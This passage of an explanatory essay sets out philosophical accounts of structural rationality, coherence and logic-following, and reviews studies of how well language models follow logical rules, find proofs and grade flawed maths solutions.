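# Structural Rationality and Whether Language Models Have It

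## What is structural rationality?

Structural rationality is the property of having attitudes that do not conflict with one another. The notion comes from the philosophy of belief and action, where it applies to people. Researchers now also look for it in language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, whose answers can also conflict.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) opens with two everyday cases. In the first, a cook believes that he is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that he has overcooked the eggs. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three. We can see this fault without checking the eggs or deciding which belief he should give up. In the second, a shopper intends to buy groceries today and believes that this requires getting on her bike now, but does not intend to get on it now. Her plan cannot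 succeed on her own view of what it requires, even though either shopping or staying at home would be fine and she may well be right about the bike.

Philosophers call beliefs, credences, intentions and preferences "attitudes". To believe a claim is to take it as true. A credence is the strength of a belief as a number from 0 to 1, so someone with a credence of 0.9 in rain tomorrow is nearly sure of it. To intend something is to have settled on doing it, which is more than wishing for it, and to prefer A to B is to rank A above B. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon calls such states "judgment-sensitive", meaning that they respond to reasoning. Perceptions do not respond in this way. A straight stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight, and that person is not incoherent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Structural Rationality* point out, coherence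 in this sense usually means only that attitudes do not conflict, not that they support one another. Someone who believes that Lima is in Peru and that seven is a prime number has coherent beliefs, though neither belief supports the other.

### Coherence and responding to reasons

Substantive rationality is responding correctly to one's evidence and other reasons. Someone who bets his life savings on a horse race probably lacks it, and so does someone who believes in astrology, but the attitudes of each may still be consistent with one another. The gambler, for example, may want the thrill even at that risk.

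Philosophers had a particular motive for prising the two apart. Stephen Darwall, in a book of 1983, discussed a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells in adapted form. Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver, but does not intend to use a cleaver. Jo is irrational in the same way as the shopper. If all irrationality were a failure to respond to reasons, it would follow that Jo has a strong reason to use the cleaver, and anyone could acquire a reason for an atrocity just by adopting a suitable aim. Darwall's way out was to say that Jo violates a requirement of coherence, from which nothing follows about what Jo has reason to do. Belief works similarly. Ali believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, and these two beliefs do not give him a good reason to believe that he can fly. If they did, as the philosopher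 John Broome observed, every belief would justify itself, since every claim entails itself. (Whether anyone has a reason to be coherent in the first place is a separate dispute.)

Structural faults typically lie in a combination of attitudes. For example, Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal will prefer the second belief, an anarcho-capitalist will prefer the first, and someone with no politics may have no opinion, but all of them can agree that the two beliefs conflict. This is only a rule of thumb. Broome counts a single belief of the form "p and not-p" as structurally irrational, and some bad combinations are not structurally irrational. Intending to go to a job interview tomorrow and intending to wear swim shorts tomorrow is a bad combination because there are reasons against it, but the two intentions do not conflict.

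An observer can also find a structural fault while knowing almost nothing about the person's situation. Whether it makes sense for someone to plan on medical school depends on her information about her chances, the costs, and whether she would enjoy being a doctor. But if she intends to go, believes that she must first take the entrance exam, and does not intend to take it, those three facts are enough to establish a fault. The same pattern would be a fault in any other subject. Likewise, believing p and believing not-p is a fault whatever p is, and the formal requirements on beliefs, credences and preferences are patterns of this kind. This helps anyone examining a language model, who can tell without an answer key that two contradictory answers cannot both be true.

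### Are there really two kinds of rationality?

In their encyclopedia entry, Benjamin Kiesewetter and Alex Worsnip sort the philosophers into four camps, and they themselves belong to different ones.

Broome, and Scanlon in his earlier work, use "rationality" to mean only coherence. Broome argues that how rational people are depends only on what is in their minds. In his example, Lois has some fish that, unknown to her, contains salmonella. She has a decisive reason not to eat it, but it would not be irrational for her to eat it. He concludes that rationality cannot consist in responding to one's reasons. Opponents reply that only the reasons accessible through her evidence count, and those supported eating the fish. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since Broome does not deny that people ought to do what their reasons support. Few epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge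 and belief) have adopted his usage, and most hold that a person who disregards the evidence is irrational even if her beliefs are coherent.

Ralph Wedgwood and Declan Smithies think the two kinds of rationality are the same. If a person's evidence consists of her own mental states, then responding to evidence is itself a sort of fit between mental states. This view has difficulty with a baseball fan who believes that the Orioles will win today because she honestly overrates her evidence. Her belief lacks support, but she does not see this, so her mental states do not conflict. We can call her incoherent only by using the word so broadly that it no longer picks out what was wrong with the cook.

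Kiesewetter and Errol Lord accept the distinction but explain structural rationality in terms of substantive rationality. On their view, a combination of attitudes is structurally irrational when at least one of them must lack adequate support, whatever the person's situation. This works well for contradictory beliefs, because no body of evidence sufficiently supports both. The view has more trouble when a person's reasons permit more than one attitude. Evidence that permits a credence of 0.6 in a claim might also permit 0.61, and so permit either 0.4 or 0.39 in the claim's negation. A person with credences of 0.61 and 0.4 would then have adequate support for each, even though the two are incoherent because they add up to more than 1. The shopper raises the same problem if her reasons permitted her either to go or to stay.

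Kiesewetter replies that the shopper does have a reason against her combination of attitudes, because people who keep intentions they will not carry out risk wasting resources. For credences, defenders of the reduction can deny that evidence ever permits more than one exact credence, or say that it permits a vague credence instead. Either claim is a lot to accept just to save the reduction, and the credence case remains the best evidence against it. *Structural Irrationality Does Not Consist in Having Attitudes You Ought Not to Have* also argues against the reduction, focusing on three assumptions the reduction needs about how permissions and oughts are related, each of which may look plausible in isolation.

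Some philosophers reverse the reduction and explain reasons in terms of coherence. Michael Smith and Julia Markovits hold, roughly, that a person has a reason to do whatever she would be motivated to do if her attitudes were coherent. But there is usually more than one way to make an incoherent set of attitudes coherent, and different ways lead to different motives, so it is unclear what her reasons are.

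Worsnip holds that both kinds of rationality are genuine and that neither reduces to the other, so he must explain what happens when they conflict. Given his evidence, Ali should not believe that he can fly, but coherence with his other beliefs seems to favour believing it. The conflict mostly disappears if coherence rules out only the combination of attitudes, because Ali can then become coherent by giving up his belief that he is Superman, as his evidence favours. Worsnip thinks that subtler conflicts remain in special cases.

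Only Wedgwood and Smithies, then, would reject the distinction between being coherent and responding well to reasons. Everyone else can accept that a person might do one without the other, whatever terms they use.

### Nida-Rümelin's earlier use of the phrase

Kiesewetter and Worsnip trace the current meaning of "structural rationality" to Scanlon's chapter *Structural Irrationality* (2007). Julian Nida-Rümelin had used the phrase earlier with a different meaning. The encyclopedia dates his use to 2001, when he published *Strukturelle Rationalität*, but both the term and the idea appear in his *Kritik des Konsequentialismus* (1993).

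Nida-Rümelin calls an action structurally rational when it fits into a wider pattern of action that the agent has good reason to endorse. The pattern may span one person's life or the actions of several people. He argues against the idea that a rational person chooses, at each moment, the act with the best consequences, because a pattern made up entirely of such acts can still be structurally irrational.

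His example is a smoker who, by his own values and even counting the pleasure of smoking, would do better the sooner he stopped for good. But each morning he chooses only whether to smoke that day, and a single day without cigarettes brings a lot of misery for a small gain in health. Suppose the first day of abstinence causes 5 units of misery and each smoke-free day brings 1 unit of health. Over thirty days, stopping for good today yields a net 25 units, and stopping for good tomorrow yields 24. But if he will smoke again tomorrow whatever he does today, abstaining today yields minus 4 and smoking yields 0. So he smokes today, and the same calculation leads him to smoke again tomorrow.

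Nida-Rümelin's stronger claim, that smoking today can be the better choice whatever happens afterwards, cannot be right as it stands. If the smoker will stop for good tomorrow in any case, abstaining today means stopping a day earlier, which by hypothesis is better. But the example needs only a weaker premise. On the numbers above, abstaining today is better only if he is more than 80 per cent sure that he will stop tomorrow regardless, and a man who reasons like this every morning has little reason to be so confident. Nida-Rümelin insists that the smoker is not weak-willed, since he does what is best at each point of choice. He lacks a special kind of self-control, the habit of choosing today's act as part of a pattern worth having.

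The same structure also occurs between people. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both do. Cooperation in such situations is Nida-Rümelin's model case of structural rationality.

Nida-Rümelin himself says that his conception is compatible with the axioms of coherent preference that go back to the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, including transitivity, and that Scanlon's is not. He also calls Scanlon's conception instrumental, unlike his own. The first difference can apply only to Scanlon's account, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists cyclical preferences among the plausible instances of structural irrationality in the current sense. The second difference is more fundamental, because for Nida-Rümelin coherence alone does not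 settle what is rational. People have to weigh reasons to find out which patterns of action are desirable. In a comment on Nida-Rümelin's *A Theory of Practical Reason* (2023), the philosopher Paul Guyer describes the position as a combination of realism and coherentism about reasons. If Jo picks up the cleaver and carries out the plan, Jo is no longer incoherent in the current sense but is still irrational by Nida-Rümelin's standard.

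The current sense is much easier to apply to a language model. It requires a set of attitudes, or answers that seem to express them, rather than a life into which individual decisions fit.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its input is text divided into tokens, which are words or word fragments. Its output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary, called the token probability and written P(next token | text so far). A simple procedure then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the function runs again on the longer text, so a 200-token answer takes 200 runs.

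Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the model gives 0.7 to "Canberra", 0.1 to "Sydney" and 0.2 to other tokens. Greedy selection always takes the most probable token, so the next word is always "Canberra". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about one run in ten continues with "Sydney". Under sampling, the same model can therefore give contradictory answers to the same question, even though nothing in the model has changed. A token probability is also not necessarily a credence. Part of the 0.2 may belong to "the", because the sentence could also continue with "the city of Canberra".

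The model's context is the text it receives as input at each round, including its own earlier answers, so an earlier answer can influence a later one in the same conversation. Two separate conversations use the same parameters, the billions of numbers that define the function, but neither contains the other's text unless the surrounding software copies some of it. A contradiction between two conversations is therefore a different finding from a contradiction within one, where the first answer was part of the input to the second.

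Developers set the parameters in stages. In pre-training, they run the model over an enormous quantity of text and adjust the parameters to make the token that actually comes next more probable. The people who wrote the text disagree with one another, and a model can lower its error by continuing each text as its writer would. Developers then fine-tune the model on narrower material, such as sample dialogues, answers that people have rated, and problems with checkable solutions. This turns a general text predictor into an assistant that answers questions in a fairly steady voice.

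Many recent models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. The model still selects one token after another, but the steps become part of its context. If it writes in these steps that the chance of rain is 0.6, that figure is part of the input when it later states the chance of a dry day.

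## Is being rational the same as following the rules of logic?

A common view is that being rational takes more than following the rules of logic, because it also includes choosing which rules to use. Similarly, a chess player who makes only legal moves can still lose every game, because the rules don't determine which legal move to make. Rationality and following logic can seem the same in cases like that of the cook with the overcooked eggs, whose three beliefs logically cannot all be true.

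This reply is nearly right, but the rules of logic are not instructions for thinking, and there are some rules that nobody can choose to start using.

### What follows and what to believe

The philosopher Gilbert Harman made the best-known case for distinguishing logic from reasoning in his book *Change in View* (1986). Modus ponens, for example, is the pattern of argument that leads from "p" and "if p then q" to "q". Harman wrote in *Notes on Practical Reasoning* (2011) that modus ponens, properly stated, is the fact that the first two claims together imply the third. This fact is not about anyone's beliefs, and it does not follow from it that someone who believes the first two claims must, or even may, believe the third.

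Suppose Mia believes that her brother is at work, and that if he is at work then his car is in the office car park. These beliefs imply that his car is there. Then she walks past and sees that the car park is empty. The implication still holds, but she would be foolish to conclude that the car is there. She should give up one of her two beliefs, and logic does not settle which. He may be ill at home or may have taken the bus to work, and she has to judge which is more likely from what she knows of his health and habits.

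Harman sees reasoning as a procedure for changing one's beliefs, which can mean giving up old beliefs as well as adding new ones. A logical proof, by contrast, only adds conclusions, and its premises stay in place however absurd those conclusions look.

Another problem is clutter, which Harman raised in *Logic and Reasoning* (1984). Every belief has infinitely many consequences. If it is raining, then it is raining or Napoleon was a dentist, and it is raining or Napoleon was a plumber, and so on. A person who tried to draw all these conclusions would fill her mind with trivialities and have no time for anything else. This is one reason to doubt closure, the requirement to believe whatever follows from one's beliefs. The objection applies to explicit beliefs, which take up room in a finite mind. Most people also believe implicitly that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002 and that 10,002 + 1 = 10,003, and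 these beliefs take up no room.

Harman thinks that even the principle of avoiding inconsistent beliefs has exceptions. Someone who hears a clever paradox may see that some of her beliefs conflict without seeing which one to give up. If she has other things to do, she may reasonably keep them all for now and try to stop the contradiction from affecting her other reasoning.

Defenders of logic's authority have looked for a principle that withstands these points. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic*, Hartry Field holds that anyone who accepts an argument as valid ought not to believe the premises while failing to believe the conclusion. Mia satisfies this norm when she drops a premise. Clutter is still a problem, unless the norm covers only conclusions that she has some reason to consider. The norm is also not specific to logic. Someone who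 believes that a ball is red but not that it is coloured is at fault in the same way, though no rule of formal logic connects "red" with "coloured".

Another objection is that reasoning does not always involve a change of belief. A mathematician may suppose that there is a largest prime number and then derive a contradiction. She never believed the supposition, yet she is surely reasoning, and the rules of logic closely describe what she does. Harman could answer that she is constructing an argument, and that she reasons in his sense only when she changes her mind because of it. That answer depends partly on how he defines reasoning. Still, the objection shows that logic guides some kinds of thinking much more directly than Mia's case suggests, and mathematical proof is the clearest example.

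### A rule is not another premise

In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a short dialogue that bears on what it takes to follow a rule. A tortoise accepts two premises, which we can take to be "if it is raining, the match is off" and "it is raining", but refuses to accept that the match is off. Achilles points out that if both premises are true, the match must be off. The tortoise agrees, adds this as a third premise, and still refuses the conclusion. Achilles replies that if all three premises are true, the match must be off. The tortoise accepts this too, as a fourth premise, and the list grows for ever without bringing him to the conclusion.

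The usual moral is that a rule of inference is different from a premise. Harman accepts this but thinks it is incomplete, because the tortoise could also say "I accept the rule: from these premises, infer that the match is off", and then infer nothing. The tortoise lacks a readiness to draw the conclusion, and he would still lack it however many premises and rules he accepted. Harman adds that this is not specific to logic, since someone who infers fire from smoke needs the same sort of readiness.

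The tortoise's problem arises literally for a language model. A user who writes "always apply modus ponens" at the top of a conversation adds a line of text to the model's input but does not change its parameters. Whether the model's later answers accord with that line depends on those parameters.

Someone who has the readiness need not use it at every opportunity. John Broome thinks of reasoning as an activity governed by rules. He holds that reasoning is correct when rationality permits it, and that rationality does not require anyone to do it. *Beyond Reasoning Zombies* (Lawrence and Maasch, 2025), a paper on how to define reasoning in AI, adopts this idea from his *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013). On this view, the rules of reasoning, like the rules of chess, determine which steps are permitted but not which permitted step to take. Mia may conclude that her brother's car is in the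 car park before she has looked, or she may think about something else.

### Choosing which rules to use

The largest choice of this kind is which logic to use. In *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a principle of tolerance, on which anyone may build whatever logic he likes as long as he states its rules clearly. For example, classical logic permits the step from "it is not the case that not-A" to "A", but intuitionistic logic, which ties truth to proof, does not. A classical mathematician can therefore prove that a number with some property exists by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that there is none, while an intuitionist requires the number itself or a method for finding it. Carnap would not ask which of them is correct. Someone who wants proofs that also serve as computing procedures has a reason to use intuitionistic rules, and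 someone with other purposes may have a reason to use classical ones.

Field similarly thinks that we assess rival sets of logical rules by how well they promote our goals as inquirers, and that since these goals compete, there will often be no single best set. Some choices are still better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which A is true and neither of two logics ever leads from truth to falsehood, but only one lets us infer B from A. Someone who wants to believe more truths then has a reason to prefer that logic. Other philosophers reject tolerance. Gila Sher holds that logical principles rest on formal laws of reality, so someone could pick the wrong ones. On any of these views, the reasons for favouring a logic do not come only from applying its own rules.

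People also revise narrower rules as they go along, and Lawrence and Maasch give a formal account of how this works. A reasoner's state at step t has three parts: beliefs B, evidence E and a set of rules R. New evidence arrives, and then two kinds of rule apply in turn:

B(t+1) = local rule applied to B(t) and E(t+1)

R(t+1) = meta rule applied to R(t), B(t+1) and E(t+1)

A local rule updates beliefs. For example, a doctor might use the rule "if a child has a fever and this rash, suspect measles". A meta rule updates the rules themselves. If several children with these symptoms turn out to have something else, the doctor narrows the rule. In an ordinary logical proof, the meta rule does nothing, so the rules stay the same. The account also includes a "selector", a procedure that picks the rule to apply next.

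Lawrence and Maasch call a step valid when it results from applying one of the reasoner's rules exactly. They accept that every step would still be valid if the selector picked rules at random, or even with hostile intent. This cleanly separates following rules from choosing them, but it fits poorly with their informal definition, which describes reasoning as selecting and applying rules. Their formal definition makes the selector part of the reasoner but not part of the reasoning. Their "valid" is also weaker than a logician's. A system whose rules included "from 'if p then q' and 'q', infer 'p'" would count as reasoning validly each time it committed that fallacy. They could criticise it only as unsound, because soundness requires the rules themselves to be true. So following rules exactly is not enough for being logical, because the rules must also be the right ones.

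Most choices are smaller still and concern the method for the problem at hand. One approach in psychology, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes as a focus of current research, treats thinking as rational computation with limited resources. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, who developed it, model the choice of a strategy as a comparison of expected benefits with the cost of thinking:

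value of a strategy = expected benefit − cost of the time and effort it takes

Suppose a student in a timed exam faces a question worth 10 marks. A rule of thumb takes her 1 minute and gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time, for an expected 6 marks. A full derivation takes 6 minutes and is right 95 per cent of the time, for an expected 9.5 marks. If each minute she spends on this question loses her half a mark elsewhere, the rule of thumb nets her 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 marks and the derivation 9.5 − 3 = 6.5, so she should derive the answer. If she is short of time and each minute loses her a full mark, the rule of thumb nets her 5 marks and the derivation only 3.5. She should switch to the rule of thumb once each minute loses her more than 0.7 marks.

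The example is evidence against the idea that rationality is logic plus a little extra. When time is short, the student does better with a method that uses invalid steps and fails four times in ten. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and others who study rules of thumb have stressed that how well a shortcut works also depends on where someone uses it (the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also discusses this research). If the examiners start setting questions on which the rule of thumb gives the wrong answer, its 60 per cent success rate will fall, and using it will become a bad habit.

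But comparing strategies itself takes thought and time. If the student worked out the value of every available method, the exam would end before she chose one. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people learn from experience which methods tend to succeed on problems with which features, so they can quickly predict a method's value instead of calculating it. Something similar seems to happen in mathematics. In *People are rational; but are they logical?*, a Mathematical Association of America column, the mathematician Keith Devlin argues that experts find proofs mainly by recognising the type of problem and what usually works on it, and use logic afterwards to justify the result.

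But if people choose methods by learned habits, then choosing may be a kind of rule-following. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026), a paper on AI agents, distinguishes steps that work on a problem from steps that organise the work, such as selecting a strategy, and allows that either kind can use formal rules or association. So choosing and following are not two separate faculties. We can always ask what rule someone used to choose her rules, and then what rule she used to choose that one.

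### Rules that nobody can choose to adopt

This series of questions has to stop somewhere. In lectures in the 1970s, the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that it stops at rules nobody could have chosen. Romina Padró developed the argument in her 2015 doctoral dissertation and named it the adoption problem.

Suppose Harry has never inferred a particular case from a general statement. He accepts that all ravens are black and that the bird in front of him is a raven, but does not conclude that it is black. A friend tells him the missing rule: "From every general statement, each of its instances follows." Harry believes his friend, but the rule is itself a general statement. To use it on the ravens, he would have to see that it covers this particular case, and if he could do that, he would not have needed the rule.

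Modus ponens has the same feature. Its instruction is roughly "if you have 'p' and 'if p then q', conclude 'q'", which is a conditional, so anyone who applies it to a case is already reasoning by modus ponens. People who already reason in accordance with such basic rules don't need to adopt them, and people who don't reason that way can't. This is a serious problem for the idea that we choose a logic from scratch, as we might choose a system of measurement. W. V. Quine had earlier made a related point against the view that logic is true by convention. There are infinitely many logical truths and we can state only finitely many conventions, so we would need logic to derive the particular truths from the conventions.

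Harman replied to Quine that we need inference to make that step, but that this doesn't show we need logic. The same distinction applies to Harry, who lacks a habit of inference. People can acquire habits without choosing them, so a teacher could show him hundreds of cases and correct him until he responds correctly to new ones. Padró does not count this as adopting a rule, because Harry would not be inferring from a principle he had accepted. So the argument excludes only adoption as a way of acquiring basic rules, and leaves open how people do acquire them.

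The argument also applies to fewer rules than it seems to. Someone who can reason with general and conditional statements can read "from 'not not-A', infer 'A'", recognise an example and start making the inference. An intuitionist could therefore decide to become a classical logician. People can also decide to suspend rules. A philosopher who thinks modus ponens fails for some unusual conditionals can stop using it on them, although she will probably rely on it to apply her own policy ("if it is a conditional of that kind, leave it alone; this one is; so leave it alone"). Philosophers still disagree about which rules are too basic to adopt.

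Much of the original distinction survives. People choose which permitted steps to take, which methods are worth their time, and whether to add or suspend less basic rules, but they make these choices using habits of inference they did not choose. A language model is in a similar position, because its developers instil whatever basic habits it has by adjusting its parameters, without the model first accepting any principle. If a model does anything like choosing, we should expect to find it in which steps and methods the model uses.

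### How well do models follow the rules?

Researchers can test rule-following fairly directly, because a program can work out which conclusions follow from a set of premises. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors*, generated 383 problems of this kind and gave them to 38 models. The models ranged from Mistral 7B to GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from spring 2025 or earlier.

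The problems come from a psychological theory, the erotetic theory of reasoning ("erotetic" means having to do with questions). One of its standard examples has two premises. The first is that either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or else John has a queen and some other player has a jack. The second is that Sally has a king. It does not follow that Mary has an ace, because Sally could have her king while John has his queen, someone else has a jack, and Mary has no ace. But 60 per cent of the people asked thought that it followed. According to the theory, people treat the first premise as a question with two possible answers, and they drop the second answer too early because the mention of a king matches the first.

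Richardson and colleagues used only problems for which the theory predicts a specific fallacy. They placed the problems in twelve invented settings, such as an alchemist's notes on mysterious substances, so that models could not rely on familiar facts. In each prompt, they asked what followed and mentioned that perhaps nothing did. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, translated the answers into formal notation, and a program checked them.

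On average, the models gave logically correct answers to 40.6 per cent of the problems, with a range from 18.6 to 91.7 per cent. Richardson and colleagues measured general capability using scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. Capability had no relation to correctness (rank correlation −0.04). But the share of wrong answers that matched the predicted human fallacy tended to rise with capability (rank correlation 0.36, p = 0.0265).

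This correlation is moderate, and a straight-line fit to capability accounts for only about 13 per cent of the variation between models. Richardson and colleagues found no significant relation between capability and the proportion of all answers that were fallacies, so only the make-up of the errors changed. The conference version of the paper, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues' *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, has a more cautious title and emphasises that change. The lack of progress in correctness is harder to explain. Richardson and colleagues mention that the test may have been too easy to separate the better models, but an average score of 40.6 per cent left plenty of room for improvement.

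The order of the premises also mattered. On the erotetic theory, a person who hears about Sally's king first has no alternatives to discard yet. When Richardson and colleagues reversed the premises, 68 per cent of GPT-4.5's fallacies became correct answers, as did 50 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 37 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The effect was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models. This is stronger evidence against exact rule-following than the error rate alone, because a system that applied the rules of logic exactly would give equivalent answers in either order.

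Bao and Fu (2026), in *Less Is More for Multi-Step Logical Reasoning of LLM Generalisation*, trained three small models (BERT, Qwen2-1.5B and TinyLlama-1.1B) on chains of simple rules, such as "if Anne is green, she is cold" and "if she is cold, she is rough." Each model learned to answer true-or-false questions about such chains without error. Bao and Fu then changed the rules in the chains in ways that the models had not seen in training.

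| Change to the rules or facts | BERT | Qwen2-1.5B | TinyLlama-1.1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Remove a redundant rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Remove an essential rule | 29.5% | 25% | 25% |
| Add a contradictory fact | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewrite with one law of logic (lowest of six) | 99.25% | 95.25% | 100% |
| Rewrite with two to five laws at once | 100% | 64.5% | 99.25% |

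A rewrite replaces a rule with an equivalent one, such as "if Anne is green, she is cold" with "if Anne is not cold, she is not green". The models mostly handled these rewrites well, although Qwen2 did much worse when several were combined. Removing an essential rule lowered scores far more. Because the questions have only two possible answers, guessing would score about 50 per cent, so a score of 25 per cent points to a systematic mistake rather than the near-chance performance Bao and Fu describe. As they also suggest, the models often seem to have completed the familiar chain of reasoning as though the missing rule were still there.

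The zeros in the contradiction test are harder to interpret. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every claim, so the rules of logic favour neither answer. The test seems to reward a model for withholding its earlier conclusion when it meets counter-evidence. That is often sensible, but it is a policy for revising beliefs, which Harman said logic does not provide. All three models are also tiny by current standards, and BERT dates from 2018 and does not produce text one token after another. Their results illustrate how a system can learn what an inference looks like without checking whether the premises support the conclusion, but they are poor evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. There seems to be no published run of either test on Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

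### What machine-checked proofs add

Very different evidence about models' mathematical ability came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code.

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. A small program at its core checks every step and accepts the proof only if each one follows from earlier ones by Lean's fixed rules. It does not matter how plausible a step looks or who wrote it. When a proof passes, there is no longer any doubt that it follows the rules, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem they had in mind. Without a check like Lean's, a single slip can ruin an otherwise good argument. A day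 after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026).

A mathematician cannot use Lean's checker to decide which proof to try, and the most striking result of that day shows how much work this leaves. OpenAI's release included a proof, with a version in Lean, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game is a puzzle with many variables and many constraints. Each constraint links two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If all the constraints can hold together, it is easy to find a solution by trying each value for one variable and following the consequences. But Khot conjectured that, if each variable has enough possible values, it is NP-hard (at least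 as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check) to tell puzzles in which nearly all the constraints can hold together from puzzles in which almost none can.

The standard way to prove such a claim is to find a construction, a recipe that turns every instance of some problem already known to be NP-hard into a puzzle of the right kind. Checking that a written recipe works is a matter of following rules, but finding the recipe is not. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

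The model would not have got far by searching blindly through permitted steps until something passed. With only ten options at each of fifty steps there are 10^50 possible sequences, so any search that succeeds must be very selective about what it tries. People supplied little of that selection, at least for most of the manuscripts. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

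This is choosing in Broome's sense, the selection of some permitted steps over others. The model did not choose the logic, since Lean's rules stayed fixed, and people decided which problems to pose. The checked proofs also do not show that the model made no invalid steps on the way, because a checker examines only the finished proof. Lawrence and Maasch similarly note that a model that writes programs can leave the exact application of rules to a compiler. A system can therefore be very good at finding promising steps while relying on other software to catch the bad ones.

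### Do models choose suitable methods?

The closest thing to a direct test of this is *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), which had nine models grade solutions to maths problems in which the final answer was right but the reasoning was flawed. The solutions had steps in the wrong order, lacked an essential step, relied on a premise that was not in the question, or argued in a circle. A grader can check such a solution line by line, or can solve the problem afresh and compare answers, but the second method won't reveal these flaws because the final answer is always right.

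All nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, could solve at least 94.7 per cent of the original problems. When they graded the flawed solutions, OpenAI's o1 noticed that something was wrong in only 25.2 per cent of them and GPT-5 in 51.6 per cent. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 83.4 per cent. Sun and colleagues gave similar tasks to 195 people in the United States, who solved 80.8 per cent of the problems and graded 74.5 per cent of the flawed solutions correctly. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because the people saw only grade-school problems, while the models also faced harder ones, on which they graded less well.

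In one example, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The student's solution states that Jeff must have 20 trucks, citing an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with an equation they had not written. This was lenient but not absurd, since the solution did mention that 20 and its double add up to 60.

Sun and colleagues used another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, to classify the graders' written reasoning. They found that the graders often solved the problem themselves and then either overlooked the flaw or explained it away. A further experiment on four open models, GPT-oss-20B and three versions of Qwen3, supports the view that the answer influenced the verdict. Sun and colleagues replaced the models' internal activity for the correct answer with the activity that a wrong answer produces, and left the flawed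 reasoning unchanged. Between 52 and 86 per cent of the mistaken verdicts then flipped.

Solving the problem again is a poor method for this task, because it takes effort and cannot reveal the flaw. The models also wrote more text when grading flawed solutions than when solving problems, whereas people spent less time on grading. Still, this is only indirect evidence about how models choose methods. The classification agreed with human labels in 74 per cent of a sample of 100, and for several models it relied on summaries of the reasoning. Even full written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2025 study of open models in which 30 to 60 per cent of the written steps had very little effect on the final answer.

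A better test would offer a model several methods of known accuracy, penalize it for each minute or token it used, and vary the size of the penalty. Nobody seems to have published such a test of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. On the exam question above, a model that chose well would derive the answer when the penalty was below 0.7 marks per minute and use the rule of thumb when it was higher.

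## What does coherence require of beliefs, of choices, and of the two together?

Philosophers, statisticians and economists have each worked out part of what coherence requires. Philosophers have mainly studied beliefs and intentions, statisticians have studied credences, and economists have studied choices. Some of the requirements they propose are hard to deny, and others have well-known counterexamples.

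### Consistency and closure

A set of beliefs is consistent if all of them could be true together. The cook with the overcooked eggs has beliefs that could not. Closure is a stronger requirement, under which the set must also include whatever its beliefs imply. If Ali, who believes he is Superman, has no view on whether he himself can fly, his beliefs are consistent but not closed, because they imply that he can.

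Both requirements must be restricted to be plausible for people. Harman objected that closure would fill a mind with trivialities, so Broome applies it only to conclusions that the person cares about. Consistency has a similar problem when only a long proof would reveal a contradiction. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a system for deriving arithmetic from logic, and did not see that it was contradictory until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902. It seems wrong to call him irrational for not noticing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers conclude that inconsistent beliefs are irrational only when the person recognises the inconsistency. This excuses Frege, but it also excuses someone who never compares her beliefs. We could instead count every obvious contradiction as a fault, whether or not the person has noticed it, although what counts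 as obvious is vague.

Neither restriction helps with the preface paradox. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) pointed out that authors sometimes admit in a preface that their book contains errors. Such an author believes each claim in the book, or he would not have made it. If readers have found mistakes in his earlier books, he also has good reason to believe that at least one claim in this one is false. He knows that these beliefs cannot all be true.

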